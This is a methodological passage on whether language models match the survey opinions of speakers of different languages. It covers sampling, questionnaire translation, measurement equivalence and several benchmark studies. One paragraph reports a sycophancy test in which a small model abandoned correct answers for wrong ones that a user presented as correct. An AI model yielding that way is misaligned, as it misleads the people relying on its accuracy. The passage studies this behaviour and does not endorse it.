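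The national average is reliable by comparison, but it reveals very little about a small group. Suppose 80% of the group supports some policy and 40% of everyone else does. The national figure is then

$$0.1 \times 80\% + 0.9 \times 40\% = 44\%$$

If a group makes up 10% of a survey's sample, and 80% of the group supports a policy that 40% of the other respondents support, the national figure is 44%. Without the group, it would be 40%. This 4-point difference is not much larger than the survey's margin of error, even though the group and the others are 40 points apart. Readers also can't work out the group's view from the national figure alone. It would still be 44% if nobody in the group supported the policy and about 49% of the others did, or if the whole group supported it and about 38% of the others did.

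This affects benchmark scores directly. A model that matched the other 90% exactly would give "support" a probability of 40%. On the similarity measure from GlobalOpinionQA, the benchmark that Durmus and colleagues built, it would score 0.97 against the country as a whole but 0.65 against the small group. A benchmark with one figure per country would report only the 0.97.

### Turning a survey into a benchmark

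Durmus and colleagues had good reasons for using Pew and the WVS. Social scientists had developed both carefully, and multiple-choice answers are easy to compare with a model's probabilities. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by topic, and most fell under "politics and policy" or "regions and countries". They caution that these surveys were not designed to test language models.

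GlobalOpinionQA gives percentages by country but not by language. The Nigerian file from the WVS records each person's interview language, home language, ethnic group, region and literacy, but the benchmark includes only national percentages. It also omits the number of respondents, so users cannot calculate a margin of error even for the country.

The published formula for these percentages also omits survey weights, so every respondent counts equally. This would hardly matter for Nigeria, where the weights run only from 0.68 to 1.22. It could matter for the Philippines, where the capital region supplied a quarter of the interviews but has only about an eighth of the population. Without weights, the capital would count for about twice its proper share, and the rest of Luzon, where most speakers of Iluko and Bicol live, would count for too little.

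People can also drop out of the data by answering "don't know." IHSN notes that rural and illiterate respondents tend to give this answer often. At least some questions in GlobalOpinionQA keep it as an option. A benchmark that removed it would include only people who gave an opinion, who are more likely to be urban and educated.

Liu and colleagues built a newer benchmark from the WVS alone, covering 66 countries. They kept 144 questions and removed those that a model could not sensibly answer, such as questions about personal experience. The Nigerian survey team had added its own questions about whether a man may have several wives and how far people trust village elders. These cannot be used to compare countries because no other country's team asked them, although they may matter more to a Hausa-speaking villager than a question about the International Monetary Fund.

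They counted more than 50 translations of the WVS questionnaire and used some of them to question models in eight languages. Using these translations saves researchers from translating the survey again with software. But they too grouped the human answers by country. If their method were applied to Hausa, the model's answers in Hausa would be compared with those of all Nigerian respondents, 71.5% of whom were interviewed in another language.

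Either team could have sorted the WVS answers by home language, since anyone can download the data. In Nigeria, this would give usable figures for Hausa and Yorùbá speakers and rough ones for Igbo speakers, but the 18 Tiv speakers are too few for any useful estimate.

### What Afrobarometer adds

Afrobarometer interviewed 1,600 Nigerians in April and May 2017, eight in each of 200 small areas, which limits the clustering problem. It offered the interview in English, Hausa, Yorùbá, Igbo and Pidgin (Afrobarometer, 2018), one language more than the WVS team offered a few months later. The World Bank's *Language of interview (Q103)*, a catalogue page for the same data, shows that 49.9% of interviews were in English, 32.7% in Hausa, 10.9% in Yorùbá, 3.3% in Pidgin and 2.7% in Igbo. Eight people were interviewed mainly in another language.

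The improvement over the WVS is small. English still accounts for half the interviews, and the share in Igbo is slightly lower. The larger sample probably matters more than the extra language. It has 523 interviews in Hausa, compared with 352 in the WVS, which narrows the margin of error from about 5.2 to 4.3 points before any design effect. In Ethiopia, Afrobarometer's partner interviewed 2,400 people in 2019–20, about twice as many as the WVS team.

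Researchers can also combine survey rounds. Afrobarometer (2021) repeated the Nigerian survey in early 2020 with 1,599 people and the same five languages. Together, the two rounds would include about 320 speakers of a language spoken by 10% of the population, giving a margin of error of 5.5 points, as long as the question stayed the same and opinions changed little between rounds. The response rate fell from 98% to 71%, but 98% looks implausibly high, and the drop may reflect how the two teams counted failed visits more than any change among Nigerians.

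Neither GlobalOpinionQA nor the benchmark by Liu and colleagues uses Afrobarometer. Afrobarometer's questions are mostly about democracy, government services and living conditions, so it could not replace the WVS on religion or the family. But GlobalOpinionQA's questions are largely political, and Afrobarometer could add answers on politics from Hausa speakers in Niger as well as in Nigeria.

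## How translation changes what is being asked

The World Values Survey interviewed some Nigerians in Hausa and others in English. An analyst who combines their answers assumes that both groups answered the same questions, as does a researcher who gives a language model a translated questionnaire. Survey methodologists have studied for decades when this assumption holds, and three studies from 2026 show how much a model's answers can shift when the language or wording changes.

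### Four kinds of loss

Sometimes the target language has no equivalent for a word. An American questionnaire might ask, "Do you have difficulty walking several blocks?" *Measurement Instruments in Cross-National Surveys* (Behr, Braun and Dorer, 2016) gives this as a case where a German version may need a distance in metres, because city blocks are a feature of American town planning. Someone then has to decide how many metres "several blocks" means, whereas the American respondents each decided that for themselves.

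Grammar can cause the same problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) tested language models for stereotypes with pairs of sentences. In one pair, a nurse finishes a night shift, and either "she" or "he" is exhausted. The Swahili prefix *a-* can mean either, so pairs like this can become identical in translation. Kumar discarded 14 of 362 Swahili translations for this reason.

A concept can also exist in both languages but carry different associations. The US Census Bureau asks, "In what year did this person last get married?" Korean has words for marriage and for "last", but many Korean speakers who tried out the translation thought of marriage as something that happens once. Behr and colleagues report that these speakers took the question to be about recent weddings, and that those who had been married for a long time thought it didn't apply to them. The translators dropped "last"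 and added an instruction.

Changes in politeness and strength are easier to overlook. Korean verbs mark politeness, and in Kumar's test many translated pairs had mismatched levels of it. A model that prefers one sentence may then be responding to its politeness rather than the stereotype. A language model judged these translations, so Korean speakers still need to check this example. *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (Behr and Hanke, 2019) gives an example from the German translation of the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey, which native speakers did check. The German version of "I have felt downhearted and depressed" used *depressiv*, which is closer to a medical diagnosis than to a low mood. Somebody who would readily agree with the English statement might hesitate over the German one.

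The remaining loss occurs before translation, when the English source omits a topic that matters locally. A better translator could fix *depressiv* but could not add the missing questions. Kumar wrote 21 extra test items directly in the seven target languages, three in each. The Hindi items, which a native speaker checked, cover topics including caste and regional origin. Others cover labour migration in Arabic, university prestige in Korean and tribal affiliation in Swahili. Kumar left these items out of every comparison because they have no English counterparts. The cross-national benchmarks likewise omit the Nigerian survey team's questions about village elders and men with several wives.

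### How survey teams check a translation

Most cross-national survey teams write one questionnaire, usually in English, and translate it for every country. Behr and colleagues recommend a team procedure known as TRAPD, after its steps of translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two people translate the questionnaire independently, then discuss their versions with a reviewer. An adjudicator with survey experience settles any remaining disagreements. The team tests the translation on a small sample of the target population and records its decisions.

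The older check is back-translation. One person translates the questionnaire, a second translates it back into English without improving it, and someone compares the two English texts. The method appeals to projects whose managers cannot read the target language, and it remains common. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Survey Translation and Back Translation*, a guide for field researchers, still recommends it.

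Back-translation can miss bad translations because a literal translation is easy to reverse, whether or not it is any good. Behr and colleagues repeat an example from the methodologist Janet Harkness. The German phrase *das Leben in vollen Zügen genießen* means to live life to the full, but *Zügen* can also mean trains. A poor translator writes "enjoy life in full trains", and a second, equally literal translator turns this back into the original German word for word. The two German versions match perfectly, although no English speaker would understand the translation. A natural translation would probably come back in slightly different words, so a checker would be more likely to query it than the literal one.

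Behr and Hanke give real cases of back-translation missing problems and raising false alarms. It missed a problem with the German word *depressiv*, because the word comes back as "depressed". It raised a false alarm over "club, society or an association", which came back as "an association, a collective or a federation". But it did catch a German version of "campaigning" that referred only to election campaigns. The cases come from a larger study, Behr's *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), which compared the back-translation records of the European Quality of Life Survey with checks by native speakers. Back-translation had missed many problems, and when additional people compared the same English texts, they did not flag the same faults.

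This doesn't prove that the team procedure works better. In 2019, Behr and Hanke presented a plan for an experiment to test this, but they had no results yet. They cited an earlier experiment by Epstein and colleagues on a health questionnaire, in which an expert committee added value and back-translation did not. The main argument for a team is that its members judge the translation in the language respondents will hear.

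Pretesting catches problems that careful translators miss, as it did with the Korean marriage question. One method is the cognitive interview, in which researchers ask people how they understood a question and why they answered as they did. Few surveys can afford to do this in every country. The European Social Survey holds such interviews in only some of its countries and usually runs a larger trial in only two. If a trial shows that a question is flawed, a national team can do little once the English text is final, so the survey has teams translate a draft first. *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey (ESS)* (Dorer, 2011) describes how two teams did this and how their comments changed the final English wording.

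Behr and colleagues, writing in Germany, say it is hard to find translators who know questionnaires. A project in Tiv would need to find two translators, a reviewer and an adjudicator from a far smaller pool. Innovations for Poverty Action says that languages without a written form, or with several dialects, need different approaches. If interviewers have no text to read out, each may translate the questions in their own words.

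Researchers who test language models often use software to translate their questions. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, used a single translation service to translate questions about values into 13 languages. They checked the translations and found them good, since the sentences were simple, but warned that such services perform poorly in low-resource languages. They also included only languages with at least 10,000 Wikipedia articles, which excluded many of the languages where the warning matters most.

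### When two versions measure the same opinion

Two versions of a questionnaire have measurement equivalence if people with the same opinion would tend to give the same answers to both. A simple model of an answer shows what this requires:

$$x_{ij} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s answer to question $j$, and $g$ is the language version she received. $\eta_i$ is her underlying attitude, such as trust in government. $\lambda_{jg}$ is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit, $\tau_{jg}$ is the starting point of the scale, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else that affects her answer.

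Behr and colleagues distinguish three levels of equivalence:

- Construct equivalence means that the questions reflect the same attitude $\eta$ in both versions.
- Measurement unit equivalence means that $\lambda$ is also the same, so a one-point difference within either group stands for the same difference in attitude.
- Scalar equivalence means that $\tau$ is the same too. Only then can a researcher compare the two groups' averages.

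Suppose two groups have the same average trust in government, and the group answering in English averages 6 out of 10. If the other group's translation uses a stronger word for "trust", and this lowers answers by one point at the same level of trust, that group averages 5. An opinion benchmark would then record a difference of opinion that comes only from the translation.

To test for this, researchers need several questions about the same attitude and many respondents in each language. They fit the model once with $\lambda$ and $\tau$ free to differ between versions and once with each held equal across versions. If the second model fits much worse, the versions are not equivalent. The 40 Igbo interviews in Nigeria would be too few for a dependable test. GlobalOpinionQA also scores questions one at a time, and the test cannot be run on a single question.

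If every translated question sounds a little stronger than its English original, all the answers shift together, and even in a model that fits well, this shift appears as a real difference in attitude. A survey team can check for such a shift by randomly assigning bilingual people to one version or the other. This looks practical in Nigeria, where hundreds of respondents who spoke another language at home answered in English. However, bilingual people tend to have more schooling and may understand a clumsy translation by guessing the original English.

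Researchers can also ask respondents what they had in mind when they answered. Behr and colleagues describe a study that found less support for civil disobedience in the United States and Canada than in Germany and Spain. This was partly because North Americans more often associated the phrase with violence, so they were in effect answering a different question. But trust in politicians was also lower in Germany and Spain, which is a real difference. The published percentages combine the difference in interpretation with the difference in trust, and a better translation would not have separated them.

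When a team corrects a fault in only its own version of a question, the answers may become harder to compare across countries. Behr and colleagues point out that a mediocre question asked everywhere can be better for comparison than one improved in a single country. But keeping the original question disadvantages language communities whose concerns it misses. One way to address this, which Przeworski and Teune proposed in 1966, is to ask some identical questions everywhere, add local ones, and use the shared questions to check whether the local ones measure the same thing.

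### How far a model's answers move

Researchers can ask a language model several versions of the same question as often as they like. Even within English, small changes of wording alter the answers, so a difference between English and Hindi answers means little until researchers compare it with the difference that rewording produces.

Kumar built this comparison into *Lost in Translation*. The study used 362 English items, 325 of them from two established bias tests, and ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Google Translate put the items into Spanish, French, Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Hindi and Swahili. Kumar also reworded the English items by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and had a language model rewrite 100 of them. Each item offers a stereotyped continuation and one that goes against the stereotype. The model's score is

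$$SS = \frac{e^{\ell^+}}{e^{\ell^+} + e^{\ell^-}}$$

where $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the average log-probabilities per token that it gives the two. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher one means that the model favours the stereotype.

The average score was 0.536 in English and lower in every other language for every model, down to 0.506 in Hindi and 0.505 in Swahili. Rewording typically moved a model's average by only 0.008. The models' preferences changed direction on many items and partly cancelled out, so a lower average does not necessarily mean less bias. In six of the seven languages, item scores were about as far from 0.5 as in English. Kumar attributes the exception, Hindi, to longer sentences, in which a one-word difference has less effect. On one item about an elderly woman setting up a smartphone, the model Aya-23 scored 0.83 in English and 0.88 in Chinese, but 0.32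 in Spanish, where it favoured the version in which she manages on her own.

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large) the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire with official versions in several languages. They tested the models in English, Spanish and French. The models saw each statement on its own and chose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", in four separate runs. The researchers then repeated the Spanish and French tests with new translations by DeepL. The new wording differed from the official wording in 55 of the 62 Spanish statements, but the mean answers to the two versions correlated at between 0.93 and 0.97, except for GPT-3.5 in French, at 0.83.

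At first sight this contradicts Kumar, who found a correlation of only 0.23 after translation. But the two figures compare different things.

| Versions compared | Study | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| English and translations into seven languages | Kumar | 0.23 |
| English and reworded English | Kumar | 0.48 |
| Hindi and reworded Hindi | Kumar | 0.84 |
| Spanish and reworded Spanish | Kumar | 0.82 |
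| English and paraphrased English | Levy Yeyati and colleagues | 0.81–0.95 |
| Official and machine-translated Spanish | Levy Yeyati and colleagues | 0.93–0.96 |
| Official and machine-translated French | Levy Yeyati and colleagues | 0.83–0.97 |

The high figures all come from comparing two versions of a question in the same language. The studies roughly agree that models answer two Spanish versions in much the same way. Kumar's figures for Hindi and Spanish are somewhat inflated, because the rewordings kept the words that distinguish the two continuations and left 41% of the text fields unchanged. The 0.23 comes from comparing answers across languages, where Levy Yeyati and colleagues also found changes. When they switched from English to Spanish or French, between four and five of the ten pairwise model rankings reversed, although some of those models were almost level to begin with.

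The Spanish and French result is still a reason to trust translated questionnaires. If the official translations had caused the differences between languages, new translations should have removed or rearranged them, but twelve of the thirteen clearest shifts kept the same sign. The researchers also checked the official Spanish version for changes of meaning and flagged ten statements. Leaving these out reversed none of the clear Spanish shifts.

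There are two reasons to be cautious about the high correlations. First, a shift that affects all answers equally doesn't change a correlation. If one translation made a model agree half a step more with every statement, the correlation could still be 1, even though scalar equivalence would have failed. Second, individual results were less stable than the overall pattern. GPT-3.5 appeared 2.1 points further to the economic right in Spanish than in English, on a scale from −10 to 10, but the difference vanished when the researchers paraphrased both versions. Paraphrasing the English statements moved four models by 0.9 to 2.5 points, as much as many of the changes of language did.

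Spanish and French also have professional translators, good translation software and plenty of text for models to learn from. Spanish was the only language in Kumar's study whose average score fell no further than rewording would explain. A questionnaire translated into Twi with DeepL may not do as well.

### What native reviewers noticed

Evidence from low-resource languages is scarcer. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) tested whether models abandon a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. They used short follow-up messages in Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba. One type of message asked the model to check another answer, and another type mentioned the answer but told the model not to rely on it. Before the test, two native speakers of each language independently reviewed six messages in that language, 36 in total.

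Reviewers agreed on whether to accept or revise a message in 29 of 36 cases. They agreed on all six messages in both Kinyarwanda and Swahili, and on five of six in each of Hausa, Igbo and Twi, but on only two of six in Yoruba. Six messages are too few to show that Yoruba is harder to translate into. The two Yoruba reviewers may simply have had different tastes.

They disagreed about grammar, such as the wrong person or gender, and about how natural a phrase sounded, how much certainty it expressed and how strongly it supported the suggested answer. Some drafts implied that the answer was already known to be wrong, which would have spoiled the experiment. A checker reading a back-translation could easily have missed many of these faults, because "this may be the answer" and "this is probably the answer" are similar enough to pass.

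The two reviews produced identical wording for 23 messages and different wording for the other 13. With only one reviewer, the wording of those 13 would have depended on who that reviewer was. Awuni and colleagues settled the differences before running the test, but they do not claim that the final messages have equal force in all six languages. The reviewers were unpaid, and one of the two Twi reviewers was also an author.

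In a separate test in Twi, Qwen3-8B adopted a wrong answer on 34 of 48 questions (70.8%) when the user presented it as correct, but on only two (4.2%) when the same message was paraphrased. This result comes from one small model, and several of the others gave too few usable answers for a stable comparison. Wording also mattered in another part of the study, where the follow-up messages were in English. There, the effect of presenting the wrong answer as correct ranged from 20 to 43 percentage points across three wordings.

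### Misreading or a different meaning

The Twi result has at least two possible explanations. The paraphrase may sound less certain than the original to a Twi speaker, in which case the paraphrase is faulty and the model was right to respond differently. Or the two messages may mean the same thing, and the model misinterpreted one of them. The same uncertainty arises whenever a model gives different answers to an English question and its translation.

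It makes sense to check first whether a model can read the language at all. Awuni and colleagues began by asking their models factual questions with four possible answers, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy ranged from 22% to 51%, and Aya-Expanse-8B did no better than chance in Twi (22%) and Yoruba (24%). If a model like this gives unusual answers to a Yoruba opinion survey, those answers are not evidence about the translation or about Yoruba speakers. The models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better, but a benchmark should report such a check for every language it covers.

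Translation errors need a separate check because even a model that understands the language perfectly will answer a different question if the translation is wrong. Google Translate, for example, turned "dumb" into the Hindi word for "mute" and the name Ebony into the word for the wood. Kumar had a language model compare all 2,497 translations with their originals, and it rated 69% as fully preserving the contrast. Limiting the analysis to these raised the correlation with English only from 0.23 to 0.27, so visible translation errors explain little of the change. The model may have missed subtler errors. In AfriSyCo, even native speakers often disagreed about certainty and tone.

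Comparing several models on one translation also helps. In French, GPT-3.5 moved 4.8 points to the economic right of its English position, while GPT-5.2 moved 1.7 points to the left. Both were given the same French statements, so the translation alone cannot account for the difference. GPT-3.5's answers also changed the most between the two French versions, as one would expect if it handled French less reliably. Agreement between models supports a weaker inference. Kumar's ten models tended to shift in similar ways on the same item, but they may all have misinterpreted it in the same way or been given the same bad translation.

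If a model passes these checks and still answers differently, the question may mean something else in the other language, or the model may have learned different views from text in that language. Neither Kumar's data nor those of Levy Yeyati and colleagues can separate these explanations, because only models answered the questions in both studies. A study could test this by randomly assigning bilingual speakers to one version or the other. If the two groups' answers differ in the same way as the model's, the wording is the likely cause. If the groups answer alike, the difference comes from the model.

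## Whether models match speakers better in their own language

Models answer differently when asked in a different language, and many people assume that the answers move closer to those of that language's speakers. Hausa speakers presumably wrote most of the Hausa text that a model learns from, so the model might pick up some of their opinions along with their grammar. If so, developers could serve these speakers by answering them in Hausa, without collecting any of their judgments. Researchers test the assumption by asking a model the same survey questions in English and in another language, then checking which answers are closer to the speakers' own.

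### Measuring closeness

The similarity score that Durmus and colleagues use, 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, has the formula

$$S(P,Q) = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o P(o)\log_2\frac{P(o)}{M(o)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o Q(o)\log_2\frac{Q(o)}{M(o)}}$$

where $P(o)$ is the probability the model gives to option $o$, $Q(o)$ is the share of people who chose it, and $M(o)$ is the average of the two.

Suppose half of the respondents agree with a statement and half disagree, while the model, asked in English, gives "agree" 90%. $M$ is then 70% and 30%, the two sums are 0.168 and 0.126, and the square root of their average is 0.383, so the similarity is 0.62. If the model gives "agree" only 70% when asked in the respondents' own language, the similarity rises to 0.83, which is the kind of rise the assumption predicts.

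This measure ignores the order of the options. If everybody strongly agrees and the model answers "agree", the similarity is 0, the same as for "strongly disagree". Liu and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's probability would have to move along the scale to reproduce people's answers. They divide it by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1. On a four-point scale where everybody strongly agrees, a model that answers "agree" scores 0.67, and one that answers "strongly disagree" scores 0.

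Scores on the Wasserstein measure tend to be high. If 10%, 40%, 35% and 15% of people choose the four options, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.92 without using any information about those people. For the same reason, a model whose answers become more evenly spread can move closer to many populations at once. A higher score in Hausa is good evidence for the assumption only if the model's match with Hausa speakers improves more than its match with other people.

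### Small gains in widely written languages

Most later work cites an early test that Durmus and colleagues ran on a single Anthropic model in 2023. They asked their questions in three ways. When they used the original English wording, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

When researchers named a country in the question, asking how someone from Russia would respond, for example, the model's answers became most similar to those of people in that country, but sometimes by caricaturing their views. About 31% of both Americans and Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that option a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when prompted to answer as a Russian. With the Russian prompt, it gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians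 choose it.

"Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models" tested whether a model's answers to survey questions changed when only the language did, using Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The model translated the questions itself, and native speakers on the research team checked the translations. Its answers did not move closer to those of people who speak these languages. Even in Russian, they were more similar to Americans' answers than to Russians'.

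Liu and colleagues got a more favourable result in 2025 with eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3 and two from DeepSeek. They asked each model to write out the percentage of people who would choose each option, and used the survey's own translations of the questions. The table gives the scores for the ten countries where they tested the local language, without telling the models which country the questions were about.

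| Country | Eight models, asked in English | Eight models, asked in the local language | Change | Change for GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | +0.028 | +0.030 |
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | +0.024 | +0.025 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 | +0.023 | +0.020 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | +0.020 | −0.003 |
| Russia | 0.859 | 0.877 | +0.018 | +0.024 |
| Brazil | 0.854 | 0.870 | +0.016 | −0.008 |
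| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.854 | +0.008 | +0.008 |
| Argentina | 0.860 | 0.867 | +0.008 | +0.001 |
| Chile | 0.881 | 0.887 | +0.006 | −0.001 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 | +0.001 | −0.006 |

Using the local language raised scores by an average of 0.015. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1's scores ranged from 0.79 for Egypt to 0.90 for the United States. Liu and colleagues report that the local language helped in over 82% of 240 comparisons, but they count any rise, however slight. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, did worse in the local language for four of the ten countries. Spanish helped least, and they suggest that it draws a model towards an average of all Spanish-speaking countries.

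The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Durmus and colleagues mainly asked whether a model questioned in Russian resembles Russians more than anyone else, while Liu and colleagues asked whether its similarity to Russians increases at all. That similarity can increase and still be lower than the model's similarity to Americans. Liu and colleagues also compared the model's answers in each language only with those of people in countries where it is spoken, so some of the gain could come from answers that moved closer to people everywhere.

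Naming the country in English worked about as well as changing the language, though it worked less well for Vietnam (0.815 against 0.837) and slightly better for Uruguay (0.868 against 0.864). Doing both usually worked better than doing either alone.

None of the eight languages is low-resource. Liu and colleagues chose countries where the survey had used a single language and the models supported it. This excluded Nigeria and Ethiopia, where the survey had used more than one language. They also scored every country in English, and Egypt, Libya, Myanmar and Bangladesh scored lowest across the models. Myanmar's survey was only in Burmese, but they did not test the models in Burmese.

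A comparison of different sizes of Qwen2.5 suggests what might happen in a language that a model handles poorly. Asking in Chinese instead of English raised the score for China from 0.796 to 0.817 in the 7-billion-parameter version, but lowered it from 0.719 to 0.706 in the half-billion version. Presumably, a model has to handle a language well before using that language can bring its answers closer to those of speakers. Many current models may handle Hausa as poorly as the smallest Qwen handles Chinese.

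Liu and colleagues also compared models with three waves of the survey, using 75 questions common to all three. The models matched the latest wave best. For each model, the comparison covered only countries it already matched well, mostly rich ones, so it is weak evidence of whether models keep up with opinion in Nigeria or Myanmar.

Prompting in the local language as well as naming the country can also make a model match speakers less closely. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, a new model that gives a probability for each option and never writes text. They had it answer a 24-item values questionnaire as matched Saudi and American characters. Measured along the direction of the published Saudi–American difference, the gap between the two sets of answers was 87% of that difference in English but only 62% in Arabic. For example, the Saudi characters agreed more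 strongly than the American ones in English that an organisation's rules should never be broken, but the two answered alike in Arabic. JEV is an unusual model trained mainly on English, so generative models may behave differently.

### Religion in Asia

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) tested models in less widely written languages, including Sinhala and Khmer. It used three Pew Research Center surveys on religion and society, covering India, Sri Lanka and ten other Asian countries and territories. Pew's interviewers had used local languages, but the public files give the questions only in English, so the researchers paid translators a total of $125 for new versions. About 70% of the translators were native speakers, and pairs of translators agreed well on the questions they shared. Even so, the models were given different wording from the people whose answers they were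 supposed to match.

On the Wasserstein measure, GPT-4o mini scored 0.952 on questions that did not mention religion and 0.902 on those that did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.946 and 0.899. The Jensen-Shannon figures hardly differed between the two groups of questions, so the models' apparent weakness on religion depends on the measure.

Shankar and colleagues give detailed figures on the effect of language for three open models, each in one place. They report Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance, which measure how much two distributions differ. Both range from 0 for identical answers to 1, so a lower score means a closer match.

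| Model | Place and language | Jensen-Shannon, English → local language | Hellinger, English → local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | Sri Lanka, Sinhala | 0.47 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Taiwan, Chinese | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | South Korea, Korean | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.48 |

The Sinhala result is the best evidence that models can match speakers of a low-resource language better in that language. The gap fell by about a third on one measure, but by only 0.02 on the other. The two measures usually move together, so the real gain may be modest. In Taiwan, Llama's answers remained almost entirely unlike people's in either language. Shankar and colleagues call the improvement consistent when they present these figures, but later say that the gaps persist, and sometimes widen, in local languages.

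In a separate test, GPT-4o mini judged whether favourable or unfavourable scenarios about Indian religious groups were more plausible, and it tended to choose the unfavourable ones for some minorities. Shankar and colleagues converted its choices into ratings like those of chess players. Unfavourable scenarios rated 28.9 points higher than favourable ones for Shia Muslims, 23.3 for Sunni Muslims, 16.8 for Jains and 16.5 for Parsis. Favourable scenarios rated 13 points higher for Hindus, and higher by smaller margins for Sikhs and Christians. These differences are not large, since a chess player rated 29 points above an opponent would expect to score about 54%. But a model could match Indian opinion better overall and still find unfavourable scenarios about Shia Muslims more plausible.

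### Online text and accuracy

If a shortage of text explains why models match some populations poorly, accuracy should rise with the amount of text in each language. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, looked for this pattern in 21 country-language pairs, including Amharic in Ethiopia, Hausa in Nigeria and Shona in Zimbabwe. They asked two OpenAI models 94 World Values Survey questions in each language, with instructions to answer as a citizen of the country.

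Unlike in most benchmarks, the researchers grouped the human answers by interview language and compared the Hausa results with the answers of people interviewed in Hausa. They required at least 175 respondents per language, so Yorùbá, with 170 interviews in Nigeria, would have fallen short. However, they prompted for a Nigerian citizen's answer, and most Nigerians in the survey did not answer in Hausa.

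Kazemi and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the human average by at least 50% of that average. They compared each language's error rate with the logarithm of its share of the world's websites, which they put at 0.0006% for Amharic and 0.0001% for both Hausa and Shona. Error rates tended to be lower in languages with a larger share, and this measure accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high in the languages with the least text as in those with the most. Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan were among the countries it matched worst, and the gap was widest on security, ethics and political systems.

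The definition of an error may exaggerate this gap. If people average 2 on a ten-point scale, a model's answer of 3 counts as an error, but if they average 8, an answer of 5 does not. On the survey's questions about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable, 1 means "never". A model is therefore more likely to make errors about countries where most people answer "never", as they often do in the sample's more religious countries.

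Even with a better measure, a correlation across countries would not show that more text would reduce the errors. Countries with little text online also differ from the others in wealth, politics and religion. Let $T$ be the logarithm of a language's share of websites and $Z$ some other influence on a model's errors, such as how far the country's opinions lie from American ones. A line fitted to $T$ alone then has a slope of about

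$$\hat{\beta} \approx \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of text itself and $\gamma$ is the effect of $Z$. If countries with less text also tend to hold opinions further from American ones, the covariance is negative. The fitted line would then slope downwards even if $\beta$ were zero and extra text did nothing.

What people publish online may also misrepresent what they think. Kazemi and colleagues point out that several of the worst-matched countries restrict speech on the internet, and that the people who write most online differ from everyone else in age, class and gender. Training a model on a million more pages by young men in Kano would improve its Hausa, but might do little to help it match the beliefs of older women in the villages.

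Their own results give two more reasons for doubt. GPT-4o narrowed the gap between low- and high-resource languages by about 10 percentage points compared with GPT-4 Turbo, but the analysis used the same website shares for both models, so something other than the size of the web must have changed. Part of the narrowing came from more errors in American English. The models also did better in Swahili and Hindi than the small number of websites in those languages would predict. Kazemi and colleagues suggest this is because English is widespread in Kenya and India. If so, the models learned about these countries largely from English text.

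A stronger test would train two copies of a model, one with extra text in a language and one without, and compare their answers.

### Models built for India

Developers in India have already done something similar by training existing models further on Indian languages. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six of these Indian models with six global ones, including some that the Indian models were built from. They selected 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indians and Americans gave clearly different answers, and measured which public each model resembled more:

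$$\text{tilt} = \frac{S(\text{model}, \text{India}) - S(\text{model}, \text{US})}{1 - S(\text{India}, \text{US})}$$

The tilt is 1 if the model answers exactly like Indians, −1 if it answers exactly like Americans, and 0 if it is equally close to both. Including a second country keeps a general gain in similarity from being counted as a move towards India.

No model leaned significantly towards India when asked in English. Sarvam-M, which had come closest to India on another test, had a tilt of −0.22. This was further towards the United States than Mistral 3.1, the global model its developers started from. Translating the questions and instructions into Hindi moved the Indian models towards India by 0.06 on average. Two of them then leaned significantly towards India, but only by 0.07 and 0.04.

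Agarwal and colleagues used another set of ten questions, from the World Values Survey, to place models and countries on a two-dimensional map of values. The average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the Indian models was. Asking in Hindi brought these models 18% closer to India, but mainly because it moved them towards the United States, which lies in the same direction.

"American values" only loosely describes what these models express. Asked about military rule, 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians called it very bad, while Sarvam-M assigned 98% to that answer. By the published figures, its similarity is roughly 0.6 with Americans and 0.2 with Indians. The model is closer to the Americans, but it gives almost no weight to the view, held by about a fifth of them, that military rule would be good.

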